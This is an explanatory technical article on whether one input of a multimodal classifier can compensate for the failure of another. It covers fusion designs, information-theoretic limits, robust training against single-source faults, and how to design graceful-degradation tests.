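# Fault tolerance in multimodal classifiers: whether one input can make up for the failure of another, and how to test it

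## What a multimodal classifier is, and how one of its inputs can fail

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to its input. A multimodal classifier bases the label on two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as images, text, audio or laser scanner signals. Such classifiers are coming into use in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Their designers often count on them to keep giving usable answers if one input fails, because the other inputs carry some of the same information.

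A multimodal classifier might label short video clips by the instrument someone is playing, using both the picture and the sound. A person can usually tell a violin from a guitar by either one alone. The classifier, too, can sometimes label a clip correctly when the soundtrack is ruined, but it cannot simply choose to ignore the sound, as a person can. The effect of a bad soundtrack depends on where the classifier combines the two signals and on what its training data contained.

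### How two signals become one label

Most designs start with an encoder for each modality, a neural network that turns the raw signal into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which holds the features useful for the task. The model then combines what it has extracted from the modalities, a step called fusion. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, use a typical arrangement in which the model joins the embeddings end to end and a classifier turns the joined list into a probability for every label. They also attach a separate classifier to each embedding to compare the joint prediction with the prediction from the picture alone or the sound alone.

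Joining embeddings in this way is called middle, or intermediate, fusion. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer analysis, sorts the alternatives by the stage at which they combine the inputs. Early fusion merges raw or barely processed inputs before they enter the main model. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality, then combines the predictions by voting, averaging or using a further trained model.

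Papers use the names for types of fusion inconsistently. *Exploring Fusion Strategies for Multimodal Vision-Language Systems* (2025) applies "early" to a design that joins a text network and an image network after six layers of each. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses "late embedding fusion" for joining embeddings, which the cancer evaluation classifies as intermediate fusion. Anyone comparing two results on "late fusion" should first check that both methods combine finished predictions.

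Suppose a classifier averages the probabilities from its picture and sound branches to choose between violin and guitar. The picture branch gives violin a probability of 0.8 and the sound branch gives it 0.7, so the average is 0.75 and the label is violin. Then the camera fails and sends black frames. If the picture branch now gives violin 0.5, the average falls to 0.6 and the label is still violin. If it gives violin 0.1, perhaps because the guitar videos in the training data were darker, the average falls to 0.4 and the label changes to guitar, although the soundtrack is intact.

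Gated fusion replaces the fixed average with weights that the model computes for each clip, so a poor picture can count for less. *Pose-Aware Multimodal Automatic Tagging for Greek Traditional Music* (2026) includes such a gate. When the body-pose data is missing, the model feeds the gate a learned stand-in, which the gate handles like any other input. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a model for wireless sensing with drones, adds a discriminator that classifies each input as normal or failed before fusion. Its training examples of failed camera images and depth maps are fully blacked out, so it is unclear how the discriminator would handle a smeared lens.

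Cross-attention mixes the streams more thoroughly. For each moment of the soundtrack, the network computes how relevant each frame of the picture is, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of frame features to the features of that moment. A second set of connections adds sound features to the picture stream in the same way. With three modalities, one widely used design needs six such streams in every layer. A variant called bottleneck fusion needs less computation because the modalities exchange information only through a small set of shared vectors. In standard cross-attention the weights sum to one even when every frame is useless, so a mixture of frame features still enters the sound stream and can degrade it unless training has made that mixture harmless.

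*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) warns of this danger in fixed fusion rules, which can pass degraded features into the joint representation. Late fusion avoids it, and *G²D* (2025) attributes late fusion's robustness when a modality is missing to the independence of the branches, though the model then never learns the links between modalities. This robustness is limited, because the black-frame arithmetic shows that independence protects the sound branch but not the average.

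### Five conditions that count as failure

The simplest condition is a missing input, such as when the classifier receives no soundtrack. The survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor malfunctions, privacy concerns and transmission failures among the causes. One of its examples is NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, whose inclinometer, the instrument that measures tilt, failed because of extreme temperature cycles. NASA patched the software to change how the navigation algorithms start up.

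Software can easily detect that no data has arrived, but many models cannot run on one input alone, so something has to replace the missing one, often zeros or random values. *Listening without Looking* (2025) reports tests of LAVCap, a model that writes captions from sound and images. Its attention module cannot accept a missing modality, so the testers gave it black or white images, or silence. Because a black image is also a valid input, the model has no direct way to distinguish a failed camera from a dark room unless a flag accompanies the image.

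An input may also be partly lost, as when a network drops packets and several video frames are lost. A frame counter reveals the gap. Wu and colleagues describe a common repair that repeats earlier frames in place of the missing ones. The classifier then receives no indication that any frames were lost.

Noise, such as crowd sound in a microphone or fog on a lens, is harder to recognise than a missing input. It can also push a prediction towards a wrong label, whereas a missing input contributes nothing if handled properly. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) therefore separates tolerance of lost sensors from robustness to noise. *RobustA* (2025), on detecting anomalies in video, treats complete removal of a modality as the extreme case of corruption. This is reasonable as a statement about information, since a removed input leaves none, but it is a poor guide to how a classifier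 behaves. A system can estimate signal quality only roughly, since a pause in the music and a dead microphone, for example, both produce silence.

An attacker may alter the soundtrack to affect the label. The attacker also has good reason to keep the signal looking undamaged, so a check for damage may find nothing. The *Listening without Looking* tests include a similar but harmless condition, in which the testers replaced a clip's sound or picture with that of a different clip. Both streams were undamaged, but they didn't match.

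Finally, an encoder can represent an intact input incorrectly. For example, an audio encoder may give a plucked violin an embedding close to that of a guitar. Inspecting the recording won't reveal the error, because the recording is accurate. The most likely sign available inside the system, both for this kind of error and for a well-made alteration, is that the picture and sound indicate different labels.

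### Fault tolerance and graceful degradation

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a broken microphone, can cause an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state, such as a distorted sound embedding. An error can in turn cause a failure, which is a departure from correct service that the user sees, such as a wrong label. Many errors never become failures. Fault tolerance means avoiding service failures when faults are present.

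The chain also covers the less obvious conditions. An attack is a malicious external fault that can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability. The misread violin fits what the taxonomy calls a development fault, which stays dormant until a particular input activates it.

Whether a failed input counts as a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary of systems and software engineering has separate entries for fault tolerance, which concerns hardware and software faults, and error tolerance, which concerns erroneous inputs. A dead microphone is a fault if the system includes the microphone, but a source of bad input if the system is the neural network alone. Experimenters who blank out an image or add noise to a recording are testing the network, whereas a carmaker is responsible for the sensors as well.

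Definitions differ on whether a fault-tolerant system may lose any performance. ISO/IEC/IEEE use "fault-tolerant" only for a system that continues normal operation. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, includes both kinds of definition. Its 2017 entry for *fault tolerance* in signalling requires continued correct service as specified, while its 2015 entry for systems in general requires only that the system continue functioning with certain faults present.

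Engineers have other terms for guarantees weaker than fault tolerance. A "fail soft" system keeps partial capability, like a traffic light that still alternates between red and green after its yellow lamp fails. A "fail safe" system moves to a safe state, like a traffic light that switches to blinking red in all directions. Under the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, a resilient information system may run in a degraded state as long as it maintains its essential capabilities. Graceful degradation is another such term, and TechTarget's *graceful degradation* notes that people sometimes equate it with fault tolerance, although the two differ.

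The strict standard suits duplicated hardware better than a clip classifier, because sound and picture are not copies of each other. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of intact clips, and the best sound-only model would be right on 80%. If the camera fails, a fall to 79% is about as good a result as possible, whereas a fall to 55% means the classifier is making poor use of the sound. Graceful degradation in a classifier means that performance falls as the fault gets worse but stays near what the surviving modality could support. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) expects this of a robust multimodal model, and tests a picture-and-sound classifier with one input at a time missing, noisy or cut up. Wu and colleagues set a higher target, which is performance comparable to that of systems trained with complete inputs.

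### What the surviving modality can do

If the system detects that the camera has failed and ignores its input, it can still classify from sound alone. This is the easiest case because no false data from the camera conflicts with the sound.

Outvoting a wrong signal takes at least three units. Classical fault-tolerant computers run three on the same task so that two good ones can overrule a bad one. With only two, a comparison reveals a mismatch but not which unit is wrong. The clip classifier has only two modalities, so neither can form a majority. The sound can override the picture only by carrying more weight, either because a gate assigns it more or because the sound branch is confident enough. When the picture branch gave violin a score of 0.1, the sound branch would have needed to give it more than 0.9 for the classifier to still output violin.

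Avižienis and colleagues say a system is masking errors when it routinely compensates for them, and they warn that masking can conceal a progressive loss of redundancy. If the labels stay correct after the camera fails, nobody has a reason to repair it, and the system has no spare input to compensate for the next fault. They recommend combining masking with error detection.

In other cases, the surviving modality may only reveal a disagreement, so the system abstains and hands the clip to a person. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the model accepts a prediction only when a confidence score, such as the highest probability it gives to any label, reaches a preset threshold. They found that a joint prediction less confident than the prediction from one of the modalities alone is a warning sign of error. Across four datasets of human actions, this happened more often on misclassified clips than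 on correct ones, with increases ranging from 22.0% on Kinetics-600 to 52.4% on HAC. They suggest that conflict between the modalities is the cause.

The sign is informative only if the fusion step is trained. Under plain averaging, the joint confidence can never exceed that of the more confident branch, so the warning would appear on nearly every clip. The result also provides little evidence about broken sensors. It concerns ordinary mistakes, and the second modality was mostly optical flow, a record of motion computed from the same video frames, so a dead camera would remove both inputs.

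### Three questions for the evidence

One modality can make up for the failure of another only if the two share redundant information, the part of the evidence about the label that each carries by itself. For example, the sound of a violin identifies the instrument but not the colour of its varnish, so no training will enable a classifier to extract the colour from the soundtrack.

A classifier that performs well on intact inputs may not have learned to use the information that remains when some inputs fail. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* compares two versions of an event detector that takes eight sensor channels, one trained on complete inputs and the other with channels randomly removed. The measure is AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a true event above a non-event, where 0.5 is guessing. With all channels working, both versions scored 1.000. With four channels gone,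 the version trained on complete inputs scored 0.741 and the other scored 0.982. The remaining channels therefore held nearly all the information needed, but the first version had not learned to use it. With seven gone, the scores were 0.543 and 0.586, perhaps because the last channel held too little information.

*Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (2026) examines AV-MNIST, a dataset that pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones, and finds that predictions often barely depend on the audio. The model may make little use of the audio, or the image may already be enough to identify the digit, in which case the audio would make little difference even to a model that uses it well. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the model without the image.

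The model must also be able to determine which input is reliable. Even if the soundtrack identifies the violin and the classifier has learned to use sound, it may still follow a picture that is wrong. The work on underwater robots tests this directly by exposing a model that combines a camera with sonar to several levels of visual damage, and checking whether it learns to rely more on the sonar as the picture gets worse.

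## Theory: when a second input can correct the first

The data limit how much a surviving modality can contribute, whichever classifier is used. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures this limit in bits, as the amount by which knowing an input X reduces uncertainty about a label Y. If the label is either violin or guitar, and both are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty, and a soundtrack that always identifies the instrument removes all of it.

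### What remains after losing an input

Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010, and *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) applies it to multimodal learning. It splits the information that two modalities, X1 and X2, carry about a label Y into four parts:

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

R is the redundant information, which each modality carries by itself. U1 and U2 are the unique information in each modality, and S is the synergistic information, which appears only when the classifier reads both together. The parts must also match what each modality carries alone:

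I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

Let X1 be the picture, X2 the sound and Y the label. If the camera fails, the classifier loses the information unique to the picture (U1) and the synergy (S), which requires both inputs. It keeps the redundant information (R) and the information unique to the sound (U2). *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) gives the loss, U1 + S, as I(X1;Y|X2), the information that the picture adds about the label once the sound is known. The picture alone carried R + U1, and the sound can replace only R.

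Three small cases show how much the result can vary:

| Case | R | U1 | U2 | S | Bits lost with the picture | Best accuracy from sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound each identify violin or guitar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Picture identifies one of four instruments, sound only bowed or plucked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Label is whether picture and sound match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

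In the first case, the sound gives the same information as the picture, so losing the camera does not reduce accuracy. In the second, violins, cellos, guitars and banjos are equally common, and the recording is too poor to separate a violin from a cello. The sound still raises accuracy from 25%, the rate for a blind guess, to 50%.

The third case could be a detector of dubbed clips. Violins and guitars are equally common in each stream, the pairing is random, and the label is "match" if both streams contain the same instrument. This is an exclusive-or problem because the label depends only on whether the two inputs agree. If the video fails, an intact soundtrack can't make up for it, since hearing a violin leaves both labels equally likely.

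*What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (2023) argues that earlier analyses of learning from several views usually assume that each view is redundant for predicting the target, an assumption that real multimodal tasks may not meet.

*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that there are only three equations for the four parts, so the equations alone don't determine them. For example, adding 0.1 bit to both R and S and subtracting 0.1 bit from both U1 and U2 would leave every equation true. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* uses a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. Under it, R, U1 and U2 depend only on how each modality relates to the label by itself, while S also depends on how the two modalities occur together. The choice of definition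 doesn't affect how much information is lost with the first sensor, because U1 + S is the same under every definition.

The number of bits of remaining uncertainty only loosely determines accuracy. One bit can mean that two labels are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time. It can also mean that the best guess is right 81% of the time, with three other labels sharing the remaining 19% equally.

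Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide the clips on which an input misleads. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the decomposition for single samples, in which an input's information about the true label can be negative. Suppose a picture branch names the right instrument on 99% of clips. Its prediction supplies 0.92 bits on average. On the one violin clip in a hundred that it labels guitar, the prediction supplies log₂(0.01/0.5), or about −5.6 bits, and a classifier would do better without the picture.

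### Why a classifier can leave the information unused

An encoder can lose information about the label but cannot add any. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, explains that this rule, the data-processing inequality, holds for every architecture. The decomposition of the raw inputs therefore gives an upper limit on the information a trained model can use, and the model may use far less. In the table's duplicated-signal example, a classifier that reads only the picture makes no mistakes in training, so it has no error to reduce by learning to use the sound. When the camera fails, it can only guess, although the soundtrack is enough to identify every instrument.

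Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, make the problem exact with a model that predicts a number y from two sources:

y = c1·z1 + c2·z2 + c3·z3

Source 1 records z1 and z3, and source 2 records z2 and z3. The shared part z3 might be the features that reveal an object's presence to both a camera and a laser scanner, with colour in z1 and depth in z2. The fusion model gives z3 a weight of g1 where it appears in source 1 and g2 where it appears in source 2:

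prediction = (c1·z1 + g1·z3) + (c2·z2 + g2·z3)

On intact data the two copies of z3 are equal, so the prediction is exact whenever g1 + g2 = c3. Infinitely many pairs (g1, g2) satisfy this, and no test on intact data can distinguish them.

The effect of a fault depends on how c3 is split between g1 and g2. If a fault adds errors e1 and e3 to the two parts of source 1, the prediction is off by |c1·e1 + g1·e3|. A fault in source 2 puts it off by |c2·e2 + g2·e3|. Let c1 = c2 = 1 and c3 = 10, and let every error be 0.1. With g1 = 1 and g2 = 9, a fault in source 1 shifts the prediction by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a fault in source 2 shifts it by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. With an even split of 5 and 5, the shift is 0.6 whichever source fails. The two shifts add up to 1.2 in both cases, so an even split keeps either source from accounting for most of the vulnerability but does not reduce the total.

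The same model shows why a fixed split handles a missing source badly. When all three parts equal 1, y = 12. If source 2 then fails and reads as zero, the 1/9 split predicts 2 and the even split predicts 6. A model fitted to source 1 alone would give z3 its full weight of 10 and predict 11, assuming that z2 averages zero over the data. Matching this for both sources would require g1 and g2 to each be 10, but they must add up to 10 for the split to be exact on intact data, so the weights have to change when a source fails.

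Kim and Ghosh prove only that uneven solutions exist. They note that ordinary least squares, solved in the standard way, gives the even split because it picks the smallest weights that fit. A difference in scale between the sources makes the split uneven. If source 2 recorded z3 at three times the amplitude of source 1, the smallest weights that fit would be 1 for source 1 and 3 for source 2, and source 2 would supply 9 of the 10 units.

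In a deep network, the order in which training learns the inputs can also cause an imbalance. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) hypothesizes that joint training is greedy, producing models that rely mainly on the modality they learn fastest. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a proof for one theoretical model of training. Random starting weights give one modality a lead in a neuron, and a neuron activated by the leading modality converges to it and does not learn the other. The result is known as modality dominance, and removal experiments test for it.

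*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses training from weights near zero and finds that the model first settles at a point where it has learned only one modality. Which modality it learns first depends on the statistics of the dataset, and it may be the one that reduces the error less. In this analysis, the model can still learn both, but it may overfit the first modality before it learns the second.

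### Guarding against the worst single failure

As a remedy, Kim and Ghosh change the loss that training minimises. To compute their maximum single-source loss, they add noise to one source at a time, calculate the loss each time, and take the largest result. This loss is low only if the model tolerates a fault in whichever source affects it most.

Suppose the noise is random, with variance σ² and no correlation between the parts. A fault in source 1 then causes an expected squared error of σ²(c1² + g1²), and a fault in source 2 causes σ²(c2² + g2²). Minimising the larger of the two makes them equal where possible, which gives

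g1 = (c3/2)·(1 + (c2² − c1²)/c3²)

and leaves the rest of c3 for g2. If c1 = c2, this is the even split. If c2 is larger, a fault in source 2 already does more harm through its unique part, so the best split moves some of the shared weight to source 1. If c2² is at least c1² + c3², source 1 should take all of it.

A common alternative is to train with noise on every source at once. The expected squared error is then σ²(c1² + c2² + g1² + g2²), and the even split minimises it whatever c1 and c2 are. Take c1 = 1, c2 = 5 and c3 = 10:

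| Training noise | g1 | g2 | Error, source 1 noisy | Error, source 2 noisy | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source at a time, worst case | 6.2 | 3.8 | 39.4σ² | 39.4σ² | 78.9σ² |
| Both sources at once | 5 | 5 | 26σ² | 50σ² | 76σ² |

Training with noise on both sources minimises the sum of the two single-source errors, but the larger error can increase even as the sum decreases. The two methods differ here only because c1 and c2 differ. When the sources' unique parts have equal weight, the theory gives no reason to prefer either method.

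Kim and Ghosh also consider an attacker who shifts every part of the input in the most harmful direction, up to a fixed limit. They conclude that training against attacks on both sources can protect against an attack on one, provided that the unique parts are reasonably balanced. This guarantee is limited because the training does not favour an even split. The damage from this attacker depends on the absolute sizes of the weights, as in the example where the shifts always added up to 1.2, so every split from 0/10 to 10/0 minimises the loss for attacks on both sources equally well.

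They tested the random-noise version on a car detector that combines camera images with laser scans, using the KITTI driving dataset. They measured average precision on the easiest group of cars, taking the lower of the scores with one input noisy. With fusion by averaging, the detector scored 47.4 after ordinary training, 61.5 after training with noise on both inputs and 71.7 after training on the maximum single-source loss, which is the order the theory predicts. With a fusion layer of their own design, training with noise on both inputs scored higher than training on the maximum single-source loss for the easy group (74.2 against 68.2) but lower for the moderate one (58.3 against 60.4). The linear analysis is thus a fair guide to fusion by averaging but is unreliable for their own fusion layer.

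### How large a disturbance a classifier tolerates

A classifier's label changes only when a disturbance moves the input across a boundary between labels. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) calculate a distance within which the label cannot change. Their classifier joins the embeddings from two encoders and applies one linear layer, so each label's score is the sum of a picture term, a sound term and a constant. The classifier chooses the label with the highest score.

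Suppose that the right label is violin and the runner-up is guitar. Let P be the size of the smallest change to the whole input that makes their scores equal. The bound is

P ≥ (k1·m1 + k2·m2 + b) / √((k1·L1)² + (k2·L2)²)

The subscripts stand for the two modalities, and the symbols have these meanings:

- The margin m is the distance of a modality's embedding from the boundary between violin and guitar in that modality. It is negative if the modality favours guitar.
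- The integration factor k is the length of the difference between the layer's violin weights and guitar weights for that modality. It sets how strongly a change in the margin affects the final scores.
- The Lipschitz constant L is the greatest change in the margin that a change of one unit in the raw input can cause. A fragile modality has a large L.
- The term b is the difference between the constants in the two scores, which no change to the input affects.

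The numerator is violin's lead over guitar. The denominator is an upper bound on how fast a disturbance can reduce that lead. If a disturbance affects only modality 1, the denominator is k1·L1.

Suppose sound is modality 1, with L1 = 4, and picture is modality 2, with L2 = 1. Both margins are 2, both integration factors are 1, and b = 0. The lead is then 4, and the bound is 4/√17, or about 0.97. If training favours the sound, so that k1 rises to 2, k2 falls to 0.5 and the picture's margin shrinks to 1, the lead grows to 4.5 but the bound drops to about 0.56. The bound for a disturbance of the sound alone drops from 1 to 0.56, and the bound for a disturbance of the picture alone rises from 4 to 9.

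Preferring a fragile modality thus makes the classifier less robust, both by multiplying a large L by a large k and by leaving the other modality with a smaller margin than it could have had. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it favors modalities that separate the labels on intact data, where fragility has no effect.

The theorem covers only a model whose margins and constants are already known. Yang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that training tends to give the preferred modality a larger k and the other a smaller margin, and they support this argument with measurements. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound, a jointly trained model classified 64.3% of intact clips correctly. An attack on the picture reduced accuracy to 61.6%, and an equally large attack on the sound, which the model preferred, reduced it to 11.0%.

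The bound guarantees safety only inside the radius. A dead camera changes every pixel, which usually puts the input far outside the radius, so the bound is more useful against small attacks than against missing inputs.

### When a confident error wins

The calculation so far starts from inputs that the classifier labels correctly. We can use odds to work out what happens when one modality is already wrong. Suppose again that violins and guitars are equally common, and that a clip contains a violin. The picture branch, which is right on 99% of clips, labels it a guitar, while the sound branch, which is right on 90%, labels it a violin. The picture then gives odds of 99:1 for guitar, and the sound gives odds of 9:1 for violin.

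If the two branches' errors are independent given the label, the correct way to combine their evidence is to multiply the odds. This gives 99/9, or 11:1 for guitar. The sound branch is right, so even a classifier that combines these figures correctly gives the wrong label. A linear layer like the one Yang and colleagues analyse can do this multiplication, since adding scores amounts to adding log odds. Averaging the probabilities gives violin (0.01 + 0.90)/2 = 0.455, so the label is still wrong, but only narrowly.

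The calculation leaves out camera faults. Suppose a fault makes the picture branch guess at random between the two labels on 20% of clips, and the classifier knows this rate but not which clips are affected. The branch now gives the right label with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892 and the wrong one with probability 0.108, so its odds of being right fall from 99:1 to about 8.3:1. This is lower than the sound's 9:1, so the classifier outputs violin.

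A known fault rate limits how much weight the classifier should give any verdict. Even if the picture branch were always right when the camera worked, guessing at random between two classes on the 20% of clips where the camera failed would make it wrong on 10% of all clips, so the odds that its verdict is right could not exceed 9:1. In the original example, the classifier should follow the picture only if the fault rate is below about 18%.

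Knowing how often the camera fails is enough to change the label to violin here, but only narrowly, with a probability of about 52%. The disagreement between the branches also raises the probability that the camera is faulty from 20% to about 54%, whereas agreement would have lowered it to about 12%. Confirming with a separate check that the camera had failed on this clip would help much more. The picture's odds would drop to 1:1, and the probability of violin would rise to 90%.

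### Two inputs against three

Suppose two inputs each give the correct label on 90% of clips. If one indicates violin and the other guitar, their 9:1 odds cancel, leaving even odds. If their errors are independent, a system that abstains whenever they disagree would answer 82% of clips and be right on about 99% of those.

When two inputs disagree, a third that is also right 90% of the time, such as the clip's title, breaks the tie, and the odds are 9:1 that the side it supports is right. A majority vote is right if all three inputs are right or exactly two are, so it is right for 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of clips, and it gives an answer for every clip. Defences that look for the input that disagrees with the others depend on this advantage of having a third input.

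A majority vote can correct a confident error that multiplying the odds would not. Suppose the sound and the title each favour violin at 9:1, while the picture wrongly favours guitar at 99:1. The combined odds from the sound and the title are 81:1, so when all three are multiplied, guitar still wins by about 1.2:1. In a vote each input counts once, so the label is violin. However, a vote also overrules a confident input when that input is right and the other two are wrong.

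With more than two labels, three inputs may each indicate a different one. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) creates such conflicts by replacing the visual, audio or text part of an example with material about another subject. It draws each replacement independently, so two replaced parts will seldom be about the same wrong subject. When two parts are replaced, abstention is the annotated answer in at most 4% of cases, because the intact part usually still supports the right answer. When all three are replaced, abstention is the annotated answer in about 98% of cases.

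If two of three inputs have the same fault, they may well agree on the wrong label and outvote the good one. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) warns that heat, humidity or vibration can affect several components at once, which removes the safety margin that spare hardware should provide.

### Where deep networks depart from the theory

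The odds calculation assumes that a branch's probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Training a network on intact clips doesn't test its confidence on broken ones. When the camera sends noise, the network may still give 99% even though the true odds are closer to even, and its output would not show the difference.

The information terms are hard to measure. Wen and colleagues list estimation in high dimensions as an open problem, along with the rapid growth in the number of terms as modalities are added. Two modalities give four terms, and three give eighteen. In practice, researchers measure embeddings instead of raw video and sound. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) assumes that its representation keeps all the information the input carries about the label. If the encoder has discarded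 some of that information, the estimate of R may be low even when the two inputs overlap a great deal.

Kim and Ghosh's linear model places the shared part in known positions with adjustable weights, but they acknowledge that in practice it is difficult to tell which parts of an input or embedding hold shared information. A deep network may also spread a fault out before fusion. Altinses and Schwung compare dense and convolutional layers. In a dense layer, every output draws on every input, so one bad sensor reading slightly disturbs all the outputs. In a convolutional layer with a window of three, it disturbs only three outputs, so the fault stays concentrated and is easier to locate. Their proof assumes random weights with an average of zero, so it describes a network at the start of training better than a trained one.

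Yang and colleagues' bound requires each modality's margin to depend on that modality alone. Cross-attention breaks this condition by mixing the streams. Yang and colleagues extend the bound by adding constants for each input's effect on the other's margin. These constants enlarge the denominator, so the guaranteed radius is smaller for the same lead. When they tried their two-step training method on a transformer that mixes the streams this way, they used only the first step because the model fell outside their assumptions.

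Repeated mixing can also make the effect of a missing input grow from layer to layer. *MERP* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from three modalities, compares a network's internal representations when modalities are missing with those when all three are present, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With one modality missing, similarity fell from 0.921 at the first fusion layer to 0.794 at the sixth. With only one modality left, it fell from 0.720 to 0.480. The later layers also gave more attention to the empty positions. These positions keep affecting the features of the intact inputs, whereas in the linear model a missing source removes a fixed amount from the prediction.

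The final layers, which make the prediction, may be unable to use the information that survives. *SiMO* (2026), which concerns vehicles that share their camera and laser data, observes that fusion often creates a new feature space. The final layers are trained on fused features, so the features of a single modality differ from what they were trained on, even when those features are sound. *SiMO* avoids this mismatch by training both modalities to produce features in a common space and adding them, which keeps the result in that space whether one modality is present or both.

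In the *MERP* tests, the same damage changed the decision more often for some emotions than for others, with differences of 10.9 to 19.4 percentage points. A damaged input may therefore be more reliable for one label than for another, which a gate that assigns each modality a single reliability weight cannot represent.

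## How to design a test for graceful degradation

In Kim and Ghosh's linear model, infinitely many sets of weights score the same on intact data but behave differently when a source fails. A tester therefore has to remove the picture and measure the classifier's score to learn how it handles a dead camera. That score needs a comparison, because a low score could mean either that the classifier uses the soundtrack poorly or that the soundtrack doesn't identify the instrument.

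### Three scores and two gaps

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, separate these explanations by training and testing in three ways. Their experiments use text and images, but the design carries over to the clip classifier:

- Train on picture and sound, and test on both. Suppose the classifier scores 90%.
- Train on sound alone, and test on sound alone. This unimodal baseline scores 84%.
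- Train on picture and sound, and test on sound alone. The score is 78%.

Removing the picture costs the classifier 12 points, which is the missing-modality gap. The unimodal baseline splits the gap into two parts:

90 − 78 = (90 − 84) + (84 − 78)

A baseline trained on sound alone reaches 84%, which is also 6 points short of 90%, so these 6 points estimate the accuracy lost with the picture information. The other 6 points are the unimodal robustness gap. The classifier trained on both inputs lost them because it had not learned to use the soundtrack as well as the baseline did.

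The same 12-point gap can call for different repairs:

| Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on sound | Trained on both, tested on sound | Lost information | Unused sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84 | 78 | 6 | 6 |
| 90 | 78 | 78 | 12 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 12 |

In the middle row, the classifier already does as well as a sound-only model, so better training is unlikely to help much, but a spare camera would help. In the bottom row, sound alone is enough for full performance, so retraining might recover everything lost when the camera fails.

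The split depends on how well the baseline was trained. The 84% comes from one trained model, and a carelessly trained one would make the lost information look larger and the unused sound look smaller. If the baseline scored only 76%, the unimodal robustness gap would be −2 points, which could mean either that joint training improved the sound encoder or that the baseline was badly tuned.

To keep the comparison fair, Sui and colleagues give the baseline the same architecture and pretrained starting weights as the full model. The baseline receives a null image, an input that stands for "no image", in both training and testing. The two models then differ only in what they trained on. However, a network built for two inputs may not be the best possible sound classifier, so the strongest available sound-only model is a useful second baseline.

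### What to put in place of the missing input

Whatever the tester substitutes for a missing input can cause errors of its own. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows this with photographs. After the experimenters blacked out 75 small patches of an image, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, tended to predict labels unrelated to the rest of the image, such as "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle". A vision transformer reads an image as a sequence of patches, so the experimenters could omit the 75 patches instead of blacking them out. The transformer then kept its original label or predicted one that fitted the remaining patches.

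Black frames can also change the clip classifier's label, as in the averaging example, where it went from violin to guitar. If the picture encoder was not trained on such frames, training has not constrained their embedding, but the final layer still scores it like any other. The tester would then count the wrong label as a failure to use the sound, although a different substitute for the missing frames might have left the label unchanged.

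The common substitutes differ in how familiar they are to the network and in what false evidence they carry:

| Substitute | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Simple, and works with any trained model | May be unlike anything in training |
| Training-set mean | Stays within the normal range of each feature | The combination of averages may match no real input |
| Learned null token | The network knows what it stands for | Requires training with inputs removed |
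| Another clip's input | Looks entirely normal | Carries evidence about the wrong clip |
| Generated substitute | Looks normal and fits the surviving input | Can repeat the survivor's mistake |

Replacing a missing input with zeros is standard practice, according to *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025), which does this for images, audio and video, and uses an empty string for text. What the zeros represent depends on where they enter the network. Zero pixels make a black frame, while zeros in features rescaled to average zero are the mean. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) fills gaps with zeros after rescaling. It records which values are present before rescaling, so the model doesn't mistake a real zero for a gap.

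Replacing an input with its mean isn't always safer, because the average of a thousand video frames is a grey blur that no camera produces. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that filling pixels with the mean, or any fixed value, doesn't necessarily remove information, because a model can respond to the pattern of filled regions.

A learned null token is a vector, adjusted during training, that represents a missing input. *CLARGA* (2025) replaces the missing embedding with such a vector and keeps a separate flag that marks which input is missing. This avoids giving the network an unfamiliar input, but it also means that the network has been trained on the condition being tested.

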